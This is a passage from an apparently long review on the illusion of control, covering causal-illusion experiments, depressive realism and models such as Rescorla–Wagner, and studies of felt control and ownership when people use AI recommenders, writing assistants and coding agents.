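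Settings do not automatically reassure people either. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) reports interviews with 19 users, 12 of whom felt they had limited control over their recommendations. Few had explored the settings, and some did not expect them to help. Users felt empowered when something they did had an immediate, visible effect. A dummy setting would probably reassure people most if the feed happened to change just after they used it.

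In neurofeedback, people try to change a display by changing their own brain activity. *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) compared genuine with sham feedback and found no difference in how much control participants felt they had over the display (the data were 3.8 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did). The sham group may have had an illusion of control, or neither group may have felt much control.

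### Sliders and prompts for AI systems

Users of generative AI face the same problem as users of a feed. In a survey reported in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 78.9 per cent of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. Some preferred limited options because they did not trust themselves to judge the effect of their changes. Participants in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) associated a sense of agency with being in charge of the creative process, and more ways of controlling the AI could strengthen that sense.

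Comparisons of interfaces do not show whether settings make people overestimate their control over AI output. *DimSteer* (2026) compared sliders for writing style with ordinary prompting among 16 users and measured their sense of control, among other things. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared on-screen controls with ordinary prompts among 12 users. Both interfaces worked in each study, so if people feel more in control with sliders, the sliders may actually give them more control.

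A test for an illusion of control would need three groups: one with working settings, one with disconnected settings and one with no settings. If people with disconnected settings felt more control than people with none, the difference would be illusory. People would have to be assigned to the groups at random, because those who choose to adjust settings may already believe in them, just as choosers took the box they already favoured.

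The closest experiment misled people about the AI itself instead of the settings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did a pointing task with what they falsely believed was AI support. They expected to perform better, but their workload and usability ratings after the task did not differ from those given without the supposed support.

Users may also misjudge what an AI system would do without specific instructions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices and to predict what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. The predictions were closer to people's own choices than to the AI's. Someone who makes this mistake may think a setting is unnecessary when it would have changed the result.

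### What choosing may still change

The large experiments on choice measured how likely people thought they were to win, how much they would bet or how satisfied they would be. They did not measure how far people felt they would be causing the result, which choice could affect differently. Students inflating an on-screen balloon, for instance, felt less in control when the computer told them which of two equivalent keys to press. Choosing between options that make no difference may therefore increase felt control even if it does not change people's expectations. For example, a lottery player can know the odds and still feel, after a win, that picking the number was their own achievement.

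Langer's theory, as a claim about expectations, has lost most of its support for the effect of choice, at least in one-off games where the options mean nothing to the player. Familiarity, competition and involvement have had no comparable test, and Klusowski et al. and Monson and colleagues both say that their results do not rule out effects of these factors. Involvement may also affect behaviour without creating an illusion of control, as suggested by the title of a 2009 paper by Martinez and co-workers, "Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game".

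The illusion of control is strongest when people cannot tell what their action did. They tend to overestimate their control when they have only a little, and they believe that buttons work when they cannot check. Better information could correct these mistakes, which makes them a more practical concern for designers than a general human fondness for choosing. For instance, a feed that showed which posts a setting had removed would let users see whether the setting worked.

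## Why frequent success looks like one's own doing

Someone who buys one lottery ticket can learn almost nothing from the result about their influence over it. People who repeat an act many times get real evidence about whether it works, but they still often credit it with successes that would have come anyway. Suppose an AI assistant handles 80 per cent of a user's requests well, and she opens half of them with "Good morning", which has no effect on the assistant's work. After a hundred requests, she is convinced that the greeting helps, because most of the requests that included it went well.

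### Success with the act and without it

Her hundred requests fall into four cells, which psychologists label *a* to *d*:

| | Request succeeded | Request failed |
|---|---|---|
| **With the greeting** | 40 (*a*) | 10 (*b*) |
| **Without the greeting** | 40 (*c*) | 10 (*d*) |

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 40/50 − 40/50 = 0

Now suppose that a second user has a much weaker assistant, which succeeds 10 times in 50 with the greeting and 10 times in 50 without it:

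ΔP = 10/50 − 10/50 = 0

The greeting is equally useless to both users, but the first has greeted the assistant and then got what she wanted 40 times, and the second only 10 times. Those 40 successes would suggest that the greeting works if requests without it usually failed. To find out that they don't, the first user has to think of the 40 successes in cell *c*, which came without a greeting and so had nothing to remind her of it. The second user can dismiss the greeting without any comparison, because failure usually follows it. Her conclusion is correct, but the same reasoning would lead her to dismiss a greeting that raised the success rate from zero to 20 per cent.

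*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes how psychologists study such judgements. Participants imagine that they are doctors and see the records of usually 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Some patients take a drug and some recover. Participants then rate how effective the drug is, typically from 0 to 100. In the active version of the task, they decide who gets the drug. If ΔP is zero, any rating clearly above zero suggests a causal illusion, the belief that two events are causally linked when their contingency is zero. It is called an illusion of control when the supposed cause is the person's own act.

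People generally notice real contingencies and have some idea of how strong they are, so the errors they make when the contingency is zero don't come only from misunderstanding the task. These errors also seem to matter outside the laboratory. According to *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, people who show a stronger illusion in the task are more likely to hold superstitious, paranormal and pseudoscientific beliefs.

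### The button and the light

In 1979, Alloy and Abramson published the best-known experiments on frequent success. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button and saw whether a green light came on. Afterwards, they estimated how much control they had over the light. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early experiment with this task in which each problem lasted 40 trials. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers typically compare a light that comes on 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the button is pressed, with one that comes on 25 per cent of the time.

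Alloy and Abramson ran four experiments with mildly depressed and nondepressed students. The nondepressed students overestimated their control when the button had no effect on the light but the light came on often or was something they wanted. When they did have control but the outcome was unwelcome, they underestimated their control. The depressed students judged their control accurately in all four experiments.

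Many later experiments have reproduced the outcome-density effect, in which people judge contingency to be higher when the outcome is frequent. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control in Mildly Depressed and Nondepressed Volunteers* recommends testing for the effect by comparing ratings for frequent and rare outcomes at the same contingency. This is stricter than checking whether ratings are above zero, since people may use a rating scale in their own way.

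The effect can occur even when people's self-esteem is not at stake. In *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2017), children aged six to eight judged a planting contest between two characters and had nothing to gain from either one's success. Plants were equally likely to grow whether or not a character had planted, but they grew often for one character and rarely for the other. The children wrongly judged the link between planting and growth to be stronger for the character whose plants grew often.

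### Are depressed people better judges?

Psychologists called the other finding depressive realism, popularly known as "sadder but wiser". One explanation was that depressed people lack the self-serving biases that keep others cheerful. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* proposes instead that depressed people tend to be more passive, so they press the button less often and see fewer presses coincide with the light.

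Dev, Moore and colleagues retested the finding in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), a preregistered study with samples of 246 and 134 people. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more realistically. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more symptoms overestimated their control in the first sample, and symptoms did not predict any particular bias in the second.

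According to *Sadder but wiser?* in Jordan News, one of the original researchers objected that the new study repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust findings. She also said depressive realism had only ever appeared under certain conditions. Her objections are a fair defence of the 1979 experiments, but accepting them means abandoning the popular version of the claim.

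Other results are mixed. In the mobile-phone study, where the accurate rating was zero, people with low depression scores rated their control at 14.9 on average and people with high scores at 1.2, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, the patients were more depressed than the healthy participants, yet frequent rewards raised both groups' ratings equally when ΔP was zero.

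Low ratings of control do not necessarily show good judgement either. Someone who always answers "no control" is right when ΔP is zero but badly wrong when it is 0.75. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found something like this in patients, whose judgements were consistently more negative than other people's. When the patients seemed more accurate, this was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. The depressed students in the 1979 study also judged accurately when they had control, so this objection does not overturn the original finding, but it does apply to any study that tests people only when they have no control.

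### Acting often

In the active task, participants decide how much evidence they get about each row of the table. Most people who want an outcome act nearly every time, so they rarely see what happens when they don't. The numbers below show how often action and success would coincide in 100 trials if they were independent.

| | Person acts on 80 trials | Person acts on 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on 80% of trials** | 64 coincidences | 16 coincidences |
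| **Success on 20% of trials** | 16 coincidences | 4 coincidences |

In *Interactive effects of the probability of the cue and the probability of the outcome* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2013), participants judged these four combinations, all with a ΔP of zero. The illusion was strongest when both the supposed cause and the outcome were frequent. The two effects therefore reinforce each other, as one would expect from the number of coincidences.

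People who act often might have a good excuse for their mistake. Suppose a user greets the assistant in 45 of 50 requests, and every request has an 80 per cent chance of success with or without the greeting. There is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer of the five requests without a greeting succeed. In that case, she would see a success rate of about 80 per cent with the greeting and at most 60 per cent without it. Her records would show a positive contingency between greeting and success, so she would be right to report one.

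*Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2011) reports two experiments that examined whether people feel in control because, by chance, the outcome occurred more often when they acted than when they didn't. Participants' judgements depended more on how often they acted than on this difference, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But participants chose how often to act, so those who already felt in control may have acted more.

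A better test is to limit how often people can act. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in *Illusion of Control*, gave some participants enough medicine for seven patients in every ten and others enough for only three. People with fewer doses developed a weaker illusion. Among people who only watched, those who saw fewer patients treated also developed a weaker illusion. People who are more involved usually act more often, so the frequency of their actions may explain much of the illusion that Langer attributed to taking part.

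Matute and colleagues point out that this can produce a vicious circle. Believing that a remedy works leads people to use it more, which strengthens the belief. The greeting could easily start such a circle because it takes no effort. The user might also start saving it for second attempts after a failure. Four out of five second attempts would succeed anyway, so the greeting would seem to have caused the success.

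### Results that come in degrees

Unlike a light, which is either on or off, a patient's recovery or the usefulness of an assistant's draft can vary by degree. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world*, tested whether the outcome-density effect survives when outcomes are graded. Participants saw recovery scores from 0 to 100 for patients who had or had not taken a fictitious drug, which had no effect. In the first experiment, half of the 112 participants saw scores of exactly 80 for good recoveries and exactly 20 for poor ones, while the rest saw scores that varied around these values. Most recoveries were good in one condition and poor in the other. Participants thought the drug was more effective when most recoveries were good, and this difference was about as large with varied scores as with fixed ones.

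Graded results also leave room for interpretation. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023), in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*, describe an experiment in which participants judged from pictures of tissue, some of them ambiguous, whether a patient was positive for a disease. Those who more often counted ambiguous pictures as the outcome showed a stronger illusion of causality.

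If a user rates all of an assistant's drafts generously, she counts more successes, which strengthens the outcome-density effect even though ΔP remains zero. If she rates drafts more generously when she has used the greeting, ΔP becomes positive in her records, and calculating it correctly would not remove the bias already in her ratings.

### What people expect beforehand

Expectations can change both how people interpret evidence and which evidence they collect. Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, set out to separate these two effects. They told half their participants that 8 out of 10 earlier patients had recovered after taking a medicine, and the other half that 8 out of 10 had recovered without it. Participants then decided which new patients should get the medicine. The medicine had no effect, and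 80 per cent of the new patients recovered with or without it.

The expectations influenced participants' judgements by changing how often they gave the medicine. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed how often patients received it, and only this frequency affected the judgements. Unlike the mediation analysis in the balloon game, this experiment controlled the intermediate step directly.

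*Beyond mediation* (2025), a more recent online experiment with 150 psychology students, suggests that expectations influence judgements both directly and through behaviour. Political beliefs can also have a direct influence. In an experiment that Moreno-Fernández and colleagues describe in their 2023 review, all participants saw the same data, which showed no relationship between a party's measures and economic results. They judged the link to be stronger when it suited their politics.

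### Giving some cases more weight

One explanation of the outcome-density effect is that people use all four cells but do not count them equally. They tend to give most weight to cell *a*, where act and success coincide, and least to cell *d*, where neither occurs. A simple rule adds up the cases for a causal link, subtracts the cases against it, and divides by the total, after multiplying each cell by a weight *w*:

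judged control = (wₐa − w_b b − w_c c + w_d d) / (wₐa + w_b b + w_c c + w_d d)

If all the weights are equal and the person acts half the time, the rule gives ΔP. Suppose instead that coincidences count double and everything else counts once. The rule then gives (80 − 10 − 40 + 10) / 140 = 0.29 for the strong assistant and (20 − 40 − 10 + 40) / 110 = 0.09 for the weak one. The greeting seems to work with both assistants, but much better with the strong one.

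A small change in the rule can reverse the result. If cell *a* counts double in the usual formula for ΔP, the result is 80/90 − 40/50 = 0.09 for the strong assistant and 20/60 − 10/50 = 0.13 for the weak one. This makes the error larger when success is rare, which doesn't match experimental results. Halving cell *c* instead restores the right order. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues object more generally that four adjustable weights can fit one result as well as its opposite. Unless researchers can measure the weights independently, the weights only describe the bias and don't explain it.

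### A false link that should fade

Associative theories start from learning on each trial. The most famous is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to explain conditioning. Each possible cause has an associative strength *V*, which changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new V = old V + αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the causes present. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cause and the outcome are. Besides the act, the causes always include a background, which covers everything else about the situation, such as the assistant's own ability.

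Suppose that αβ is 0.3 for the act and 0.1 for the background, and that both strengths start at zero. Five trials could go like this:

| Trial | Act | Result | Expected (ΣV) | Surprise (λ − ΣV) | V of act afterwards | V of background afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Success | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Yes | Success | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | Success | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
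| 4 | Yes | Success | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Yes | Failure | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The person has succeeded on three of four trials with the act and on the only trial without it, so ΔP is −0.25. The act still has a strength of 0.31 because most of the credit for the early successes went to it.

With more trials, the background gradually takes the credit back. Every success without the act strengthens the background, so successes with the act become less surprising and failures more so. With the same learning rates, the average strength of the act over many possible sequences would be:

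| Success rate | How often the person acts | After 10 trials | After 50 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The same rule produces both the outcome-density effect and the effect of acting often, and it makes the false link strongest when outcomes and actions are both frequent. Matute and colleagues obtained a similar pattern in a computer simulation. But the rule also implies that the illusion should fade with experience.

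### A greater readiness to say yes

People might also learn the relationship equally well in every condition but need less evidence in some conditions before they call it causal. Signal detection theory separates how well people learn from how much evidence they need by comparing how often they report a link when there is one (hits) with how often they report a link when there is none (false alarms).

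Suppose people report a link in 70 per cent of cases with a real link and 30 per cent of cases without one when the outcome is rare, but in 85 and 50 per cent when it is frequent. With the frequent outcome, they make more false alarms but miss fewer real links. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. It is about 1.05 for the rare outcome and 1.04 for the frequent one, so people distinguish real links from null ones practically equally well.

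Experiments have found this kind of shift. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a chemical helped bacteria survive. When the bacteria survived often, participants were more likely to report a link, but their ability to detect one did not change. In other experiments, participants reported more links when they earned more points for correctly reporting a link than for correctly reporting its absence. Changing the points does not change the evidence, so theories based on cell weights or associative strengths can explain this result only if they add a separate rule for how people answer.

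People with a response bias may still mean what they say. Someone who needs little evidence to say that a greeting works may also need little evidence to believe it and act on it.

### What separates the explanations

Long training is the clearest test of the associative account. If the illusion followed the strengths in the table above, it would shrink by nearly three-quarters between the 10th and the 100th trial when act and success are both frequent. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo found in 2011 that the bias persisted as training went on. The 2023 review cites an experiment by Barberia and co-workers that also found no gradual decline, even with very long training. It cites another in which the length of training made no difference. One earlier study found the predicted decline, but its task was not about causes.

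The rule can still predict that the illusion persists if researchers assume that people learn more from trials with the act than from trials without it. This assumption makes the associative account almost the same as one that weights the cells unequally. The imbalance arises during learning in the associative account and when people combine what they remember in the other, and a final rating cannot show which occurred.

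The response-bias account has the most direct evidence on frequent outcomes, because those experiments measured discrimination separately. However, it does not by itself explain why frequent outcomes make people more willing to report a cause. All three accounts can accommodate prior beliefs by letting the weights, learning rates or threshold vary with what people believe, but none predicts by how much.

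### Leaving the act out

The most dependable remedy is to refrain from acting about half the time. In *Illusion of Control* (Matute, 1996), some participants tried to obtain an outcome and others tried to find out scientifically how much control they had. Those who wanted the outcome acted most of the time and developed an illusion of control. Participants advised to act less often did so and recognised that they had no control.

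People also act less when acting has a downside. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give patients a useless drug. The drug always caused side effects for one group of participants' patients and never for the other's. Participants with the harmless drug gave it more often and believed more strongly that it worked. It is therefore especially hard to notice that a free and harmless ritual has no effect.

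Simply telling people that a belief is false often fails, but teaching can help to some extent, as *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention to reduce causal illusions in high school students* used the medical task with 40 patients to assess a course. It notes that people give the drug to most patients by default, so bringing this down to about half may be a key part of why such courses work.

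Another approach is to offer people a better explanation of their success, as Vadillo, Matute and Blanco (2013) propose in *Fighting the Illusion of Control*. The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why this could work. If a user already knows that her assistant succeeds 80 per cent of the time without the greeting, the background starts at a strength of 0.8. A success with the greeting raises the greeting's strength by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and a failure lowers it by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With four successes to every failure, these changes cancel out, so on average no false link develops between the greeting and success.

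If she does not know the success rate, she can toss a coin before each request and use the greeting only on heads, so that she can't save it for easy requests or second attempts. An even split also makes the comparison more precise. Over 50 requests, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of 11 percentage points if she used the greeting 25 times, and 19 if she used it 45 times. Somebody else should evaluate the results without knowing which requests included the greeting, since she might be more generous to those.

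If the act does work, leaving it out for a test means fewer successes. For example, if a greeting raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, she would lose two or three successes in the 25 requests without it. People who badly need a result, such as patients in pain, are understandably reluctant to take that risk. But a false belief can also do harm. Chow and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had come to believe in a useless treatment later had trouble learning that a different treatment worked.

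## Ownership and felt control in work done with generative AI

Working with generative AI can consist mostly of reading and making decisions, some of which lead to no physical action, such as deciding to leave a paragraph unchanged. Psychologists disagree about whether the sense of agency extends to such decisions. Most studies of generative AI have instead examined whether people feel that the result is theirs.

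### Deciding without moving

*The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for a sense of agency: the person intends to produce an outcome by acting, voluntarily moves their body to do so, and that outcome occurs. A sense of agency over lifting a weight arises only when the person lifts it, whereas thinking "I could lift that weight" is a belief about their abilities. The review therefore excludes music recommendations, because the listener need not move, but includes autocomplete.

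A typed prompt meets all three conditions if the AI produces what the user wanted. Silently rejecting two of the AI's three suggestions does not meet all three, and neither does letting an agent carry out its plan without vetoing it. Yet these decisions may shape the result more than the prompt did.

In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) proposes "decision-level agency", the experience of originating and committing to one's own decision, whether or not any movement follows. Kong distinguishes it from agency over bodily movements and over outcomes, and argues that deciding is itself an act. She cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and co-workers in which people reported about as much agency when they believed that a thought had triggered a sound as when they believed that a movement had. This is evidence that a sense of agency does not require movement, but it is weaker evidence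 for a separate experience of deciding, because the participants were judging an outcome, the sound.

If a user picks one of three slogans that an AI offers, a researcher using the narrower definition would use a rating or intentional binding to measure how strongly the user felt that their click produced the slogan on the page. Kong would ask whether the user felt that the choice was their own. She predicts that AI suggestions will lower ratings of decision-level agency and leave measures of outcome-level agency unchanged, but she has not tested this.

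The card-forcing experiments give a reason to doubt the prediction, because spectators felt no less free when the magician had successfully steered their choice. Ratings of decision-level agency may therefore fall only when people notice the AI's influence, but Kong also worries about influence they don't notice. Her definition excludes evaluation after the event, so checking a finished draft counts only if it leads to a decision to keep or change it.

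This dispute is partly about what "sense of agency" means, since both sides can accept that people make decisions without moving. The narrower definition suits intentional binding, which requires an act at a definite moment. Researchers studying work with AI can often learn more by asking who chose something than by asking who pressed the key, whether or not they call the answer a sense of agency.

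### The search for a real-time measure

Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, reviewed research on agency in cognitive augmentation, meaning technology that improves abilities such as memory or decision-making. None of the 434 articles they screened met their original criteria, so they widened the criteria to include related fields, and 27 articles qualified. They concluded that the field lacks a way to follow people's sense of agency while they work, because questionnaires and interviews usually come afterwards.

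The gap is partly due to the search, which covered two databases up to 2023, required the phrase "sense of agency", and defined augmentation as technology used near the body. It could easily have missed studies of whether people feel they own an AI-written text. One of the 27 articles does concern prompting. In it, Sali and co-workers found that players of a language-based game reported more agency when the game paused and prompted them than when they could type freely, although the prompts limited what they could do.

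Villa and colleagues then looked for a real-time measure in existing recordings of brain activity from 27 people who had played a card game. In one condition, the experimenters had falsely told participants that an AI system was playing inaudible sounds to help them follow the cards. Power in the alpha and low beta frequency bands was 0.13 and 0.15 units lower, respectively, when participants believed they had no help. Villa and colleagues interpret the difference as a loss of agency when people believe an AI is helping them.

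The data do not support this reading well. Villa and colleagues list no questionnaire item about how much control participants felt, so nothing links the brain signal to felt control in this task. They cite an earlier study in which more agency went with more alpha and beta power, which would imply that the supposed help increased agency. They also reverse the result at one point in their discussion, describing a decrease with AI assistance. Turning over a winning card changed alpha power by 1.38 units, about ten times as much as believing in the AI did, so a real-time meter based on this signal might mainly register wins.

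It is also doubtful that participants felt the system helped them much. When asked whether it had improved their performance, they gave an average answer of 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. Villa and colleagues report this as significantly above an undecided answer, but they treat 3 as undecided, and the middle of the scale is 4.

### What "mine" can mean

Studies of generative AI measure several things that are easy to confuse with felt control.

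| Concept | What it concerns | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | How far I determined the result | "Who was in control over the content of the postcard?" |
| Psychological ownership | Whether the result feels like mine | The percentage of the code that I consider my own |
| Declared authorship | Whom I name as the author | An author field on a website |
| Self-efficacy | Whether I could do the task myself | My confidence in doing it without AI |
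| Meaning | Whether the work was worth doing | How purposeful the work seems to me |

According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), psychological ownership can develop through perceived control over a thing, close knowledge of it, and investment of oneself in it. Control is therefore only one possible source. A gardener, for example, may feel that a tree is hers because she has watered it for years, even though she did not decide its shape.

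People can also find a task less meaningful without losing any control over it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports an experiment in which people judged advertising slogans, and some were shown the slogans labelled as the work of an AI. The label slightly reduced how meaningful they found the task and had a sizeable effect on how much effort they wanted to put in. They had not worked with an AI themselves, so they had not handed over any control.

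The word "control" can mean different things. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that some writers saw their control over an AI co-writer in explicit commands, some in a more implicit influence, and others in being able to keep their usual way of writing. A questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* partly addresses this problem by measuring ownership, control and authorship separately for the idea, the style, the process and the finished work. A writer can therefore report more control over the idea than over the style.

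### Postcards from a ghostwriter

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared how much people felt they owned a text with whom they named as its author. In July 2022, 30 people produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose another from three AI-written versions, and accepted the last unchanged. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website and filled in the author field however they liked. The AI was GPT-3, which the researchers had adapted to the personal writing style of half the participants, while the other half only believed that it imitated theirs.

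Participants did not consider themselves the owners of the AI's texts, but they often did not name the AI as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Adapting the AI to their style made no detectable difference, but with 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than one standard deviation.

The wording of the questions limits what we can learn about felt control from these results. Participants answered on a line from "me" to "AI", so they could not report that both had a lot of control or that neither did. The ownership question was about who the text *should* belong to, so the answers may reflect opinions about fairness as well as feelings of ownership. Participants may also have put their own name in the author field just because people usually sign postcards with their own name.

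In a second study, with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues compared AI with supposedly human ghostwriters. Participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to the ghostwriter if they thought the ghostwriter was human. But the gap between ownership and declared authorship was also larger for supposedly human ghostwriters, so AI is not the only kind of ghostwriter from which people withhold credit.

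People are sometimes willing to credit AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who programmed with ChatGPT to students who had no AI but could credit Google. The ChatGPT group considered 44.6 per cent of their code their own, against 80.8 per cent in the other group. Of the 29 students who used ChatGPT, only 2 claimed sole authorship, 16 would acknowledge ChatGPT or list it as a secondary author, and 11 would list it as a co-author or the main author.

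The contrast with the postcards could have several causes. The students chose from a scale that offered ways to credit ChatGPT, whereas the postcard website had an empty field. People also have different expectations for code than for postcards, and the postcard studies took place before journals had published rules on crediting AI. In both cases people felt less ownership of work that an AI had largely produced. Whom they name as the author seems to depend more on the situation, so a byline is poor evidence of how much control someone felt.

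### Copying a text or drafting it first

Lee, Yin and co-workers compared ways of using AI in a preregistered experiment with 269 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the design. Professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted an AI's text, and some worked with the AI on a text of their own. Everyone did the second task without AI. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, the collaborative group wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it.

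| Measure | Copying compared with writing unaided, first task | The same groups after the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting decline reported |
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result | Up to 29% higher | Satisfaction 21% lower |

The collaborative group did not differ meaningfully in ownership from people who wrote unaided. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed a small loss of ownership.

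The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where a rating scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is a 20 per cent drop, but the same fall on a scale from 0 to 6, from 4 to 3, is a 25 per cent drop. The declines also "persisted" only within a session of 20 to 30 minutes. People who had just pasted in a polished text may have judged their own next effort against it, which need not lower their confidence for long.

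Lee, Yin and co-workers did not measure felt control. People who paste in a text presumably feel they had little control over its wording, but that is an inference from the ownership ratings. Self-efficacy is further removed from felt control, since it concerns what people think they could do without the AI. Someone might feel fully in control of an AI system and still doubt that they could write the report alone.

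A follow-up survey of 270 people found similar patterns in real work, including tasks other than writing. But respondents chose how they used AI, and people who find a task pointless may be more inclined to copy. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI use reduced meaning and ownership among 408 participants, and that high job satisfaction weakened these effects.

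Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, in *Between the Spark and the System* (2026), tested the benefit of drafting first with 400 people who played journalists. Half wrote an article and then had an AI revise it. The other half gave the AI a title and keywords, then edited the draft it produced. Those who wrote first felt more ownership. But in both experiments, the people who drafted first also wrote more. To find out whether the order matters, researchers would have to compare people who contribute before the AI with people who contribute the same amount after it.

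Effort may also increase ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts, though *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that this only partly makes up for the loss of ownership. A longer prompt may determine more of the story, and people who instructed a computer gave themselves more credit when their instruction determined the outcome. But a longer prompt also takes more work, and if the extra words hardly change the story, the writer feels more ownership without having more control.

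Knowing how an AI works does not necessarily help people supervise it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate mistakes. Everyone watched a video about using the assistant, and half saw a version that also explained how the assistant worked. In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the explanation accepted fewer faulty suggestions. In the main experiment, those who saw it accepted more of them and found the assistant easier to use, and their letters contained more errors (by 0.67 standard deviations). Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. But the explanatory video was more than twice as long as the other, so tiredness may have contributed.

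### From a page of text to an unsupervised agent

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of about 33 students whose AI agents had written both the specification and the code for their software. In the survey, 27 per cent agreed that the code was truly theirs and 48 per cent disagreed. Half of the students had read 30 per cent or less of the code before committing it to the project. One student, facing a deadline and 100,000 lines of code, felt that the project "was slipping out of my control".

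Some students claimed the ideas as their own and attributed only the code to the agent. They may have been right, but the agents had helped put those ideas into words by writing the specification. A student who reads a good specification and agrees with it could easily forget which parts they had thought of beforehand.

Students who had read more of the code felt more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43), but with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.67. Reading code may make it feel like one's own, or people may read code more carefully when they already feel it is theirs. Students who were more accepting of coding agents in general also felt more ownership (a correlation of 0.50), so their answers may partly reflect their attitude to the technology.

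As in the short writing experiments, people who contribute less to a result probably also feel less ownership of it when they work with agents, but those experiments cannot show how large the effect is for agents. Anyone can read a whole postcard in a minute, even if an AI wrote every word, but a user may never read most of what an agent produces. Users of agents may therefore lose close knowledge of the work as well as control over it, while still putting a lot of effort into instructions and tests. The student survey had no comparison group without agents, so it cannot separate the effects of knowledge, control and effort.

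Experimenters also decided how participants used the AI, whereas people working with agents choose how closely to supervise them. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers enjoyed working with agents but preferred to stay involved rather than delegate the work completely. An average for participants told to copy and paste is weak evidence about such users. The developers might give up more control as agents improve, and their preference for control doesn't show how much they had.

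Work that an agent does unsupervised can also fail long after the user has approved it. Participants in the writing experiments answered questions within minutes of finishing, before anyone had relied on the text. People tend to distance themselves from bad outcomes, so a student who calls a working program her own might attribute it to the agent once it fails, even though her contribution is the same.

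## What a rating of control says about actual influence

People's answers to "how much control did you have?" can change with the result even if their contribution does not. This is a problem for anyone using such answers to track how much people still influence work that AI systems do. Surveys are appealing for this purpose because they are easy to repeat every year, whereas actual control is much harder to measure.

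### Control over what?

Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, drew up 13 statements about being in control in general. People respond to each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements concern quite different things:

| Subject | Statement from the scale |
|---|---|
| The act | "I am in full control of what I do" |
| The decision to act | "The decision whether and when to act is within my hands" |
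| The outcome | "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me" |
| Responsibility for the outcome | "I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions" |
| One's life as a whole | "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else" |

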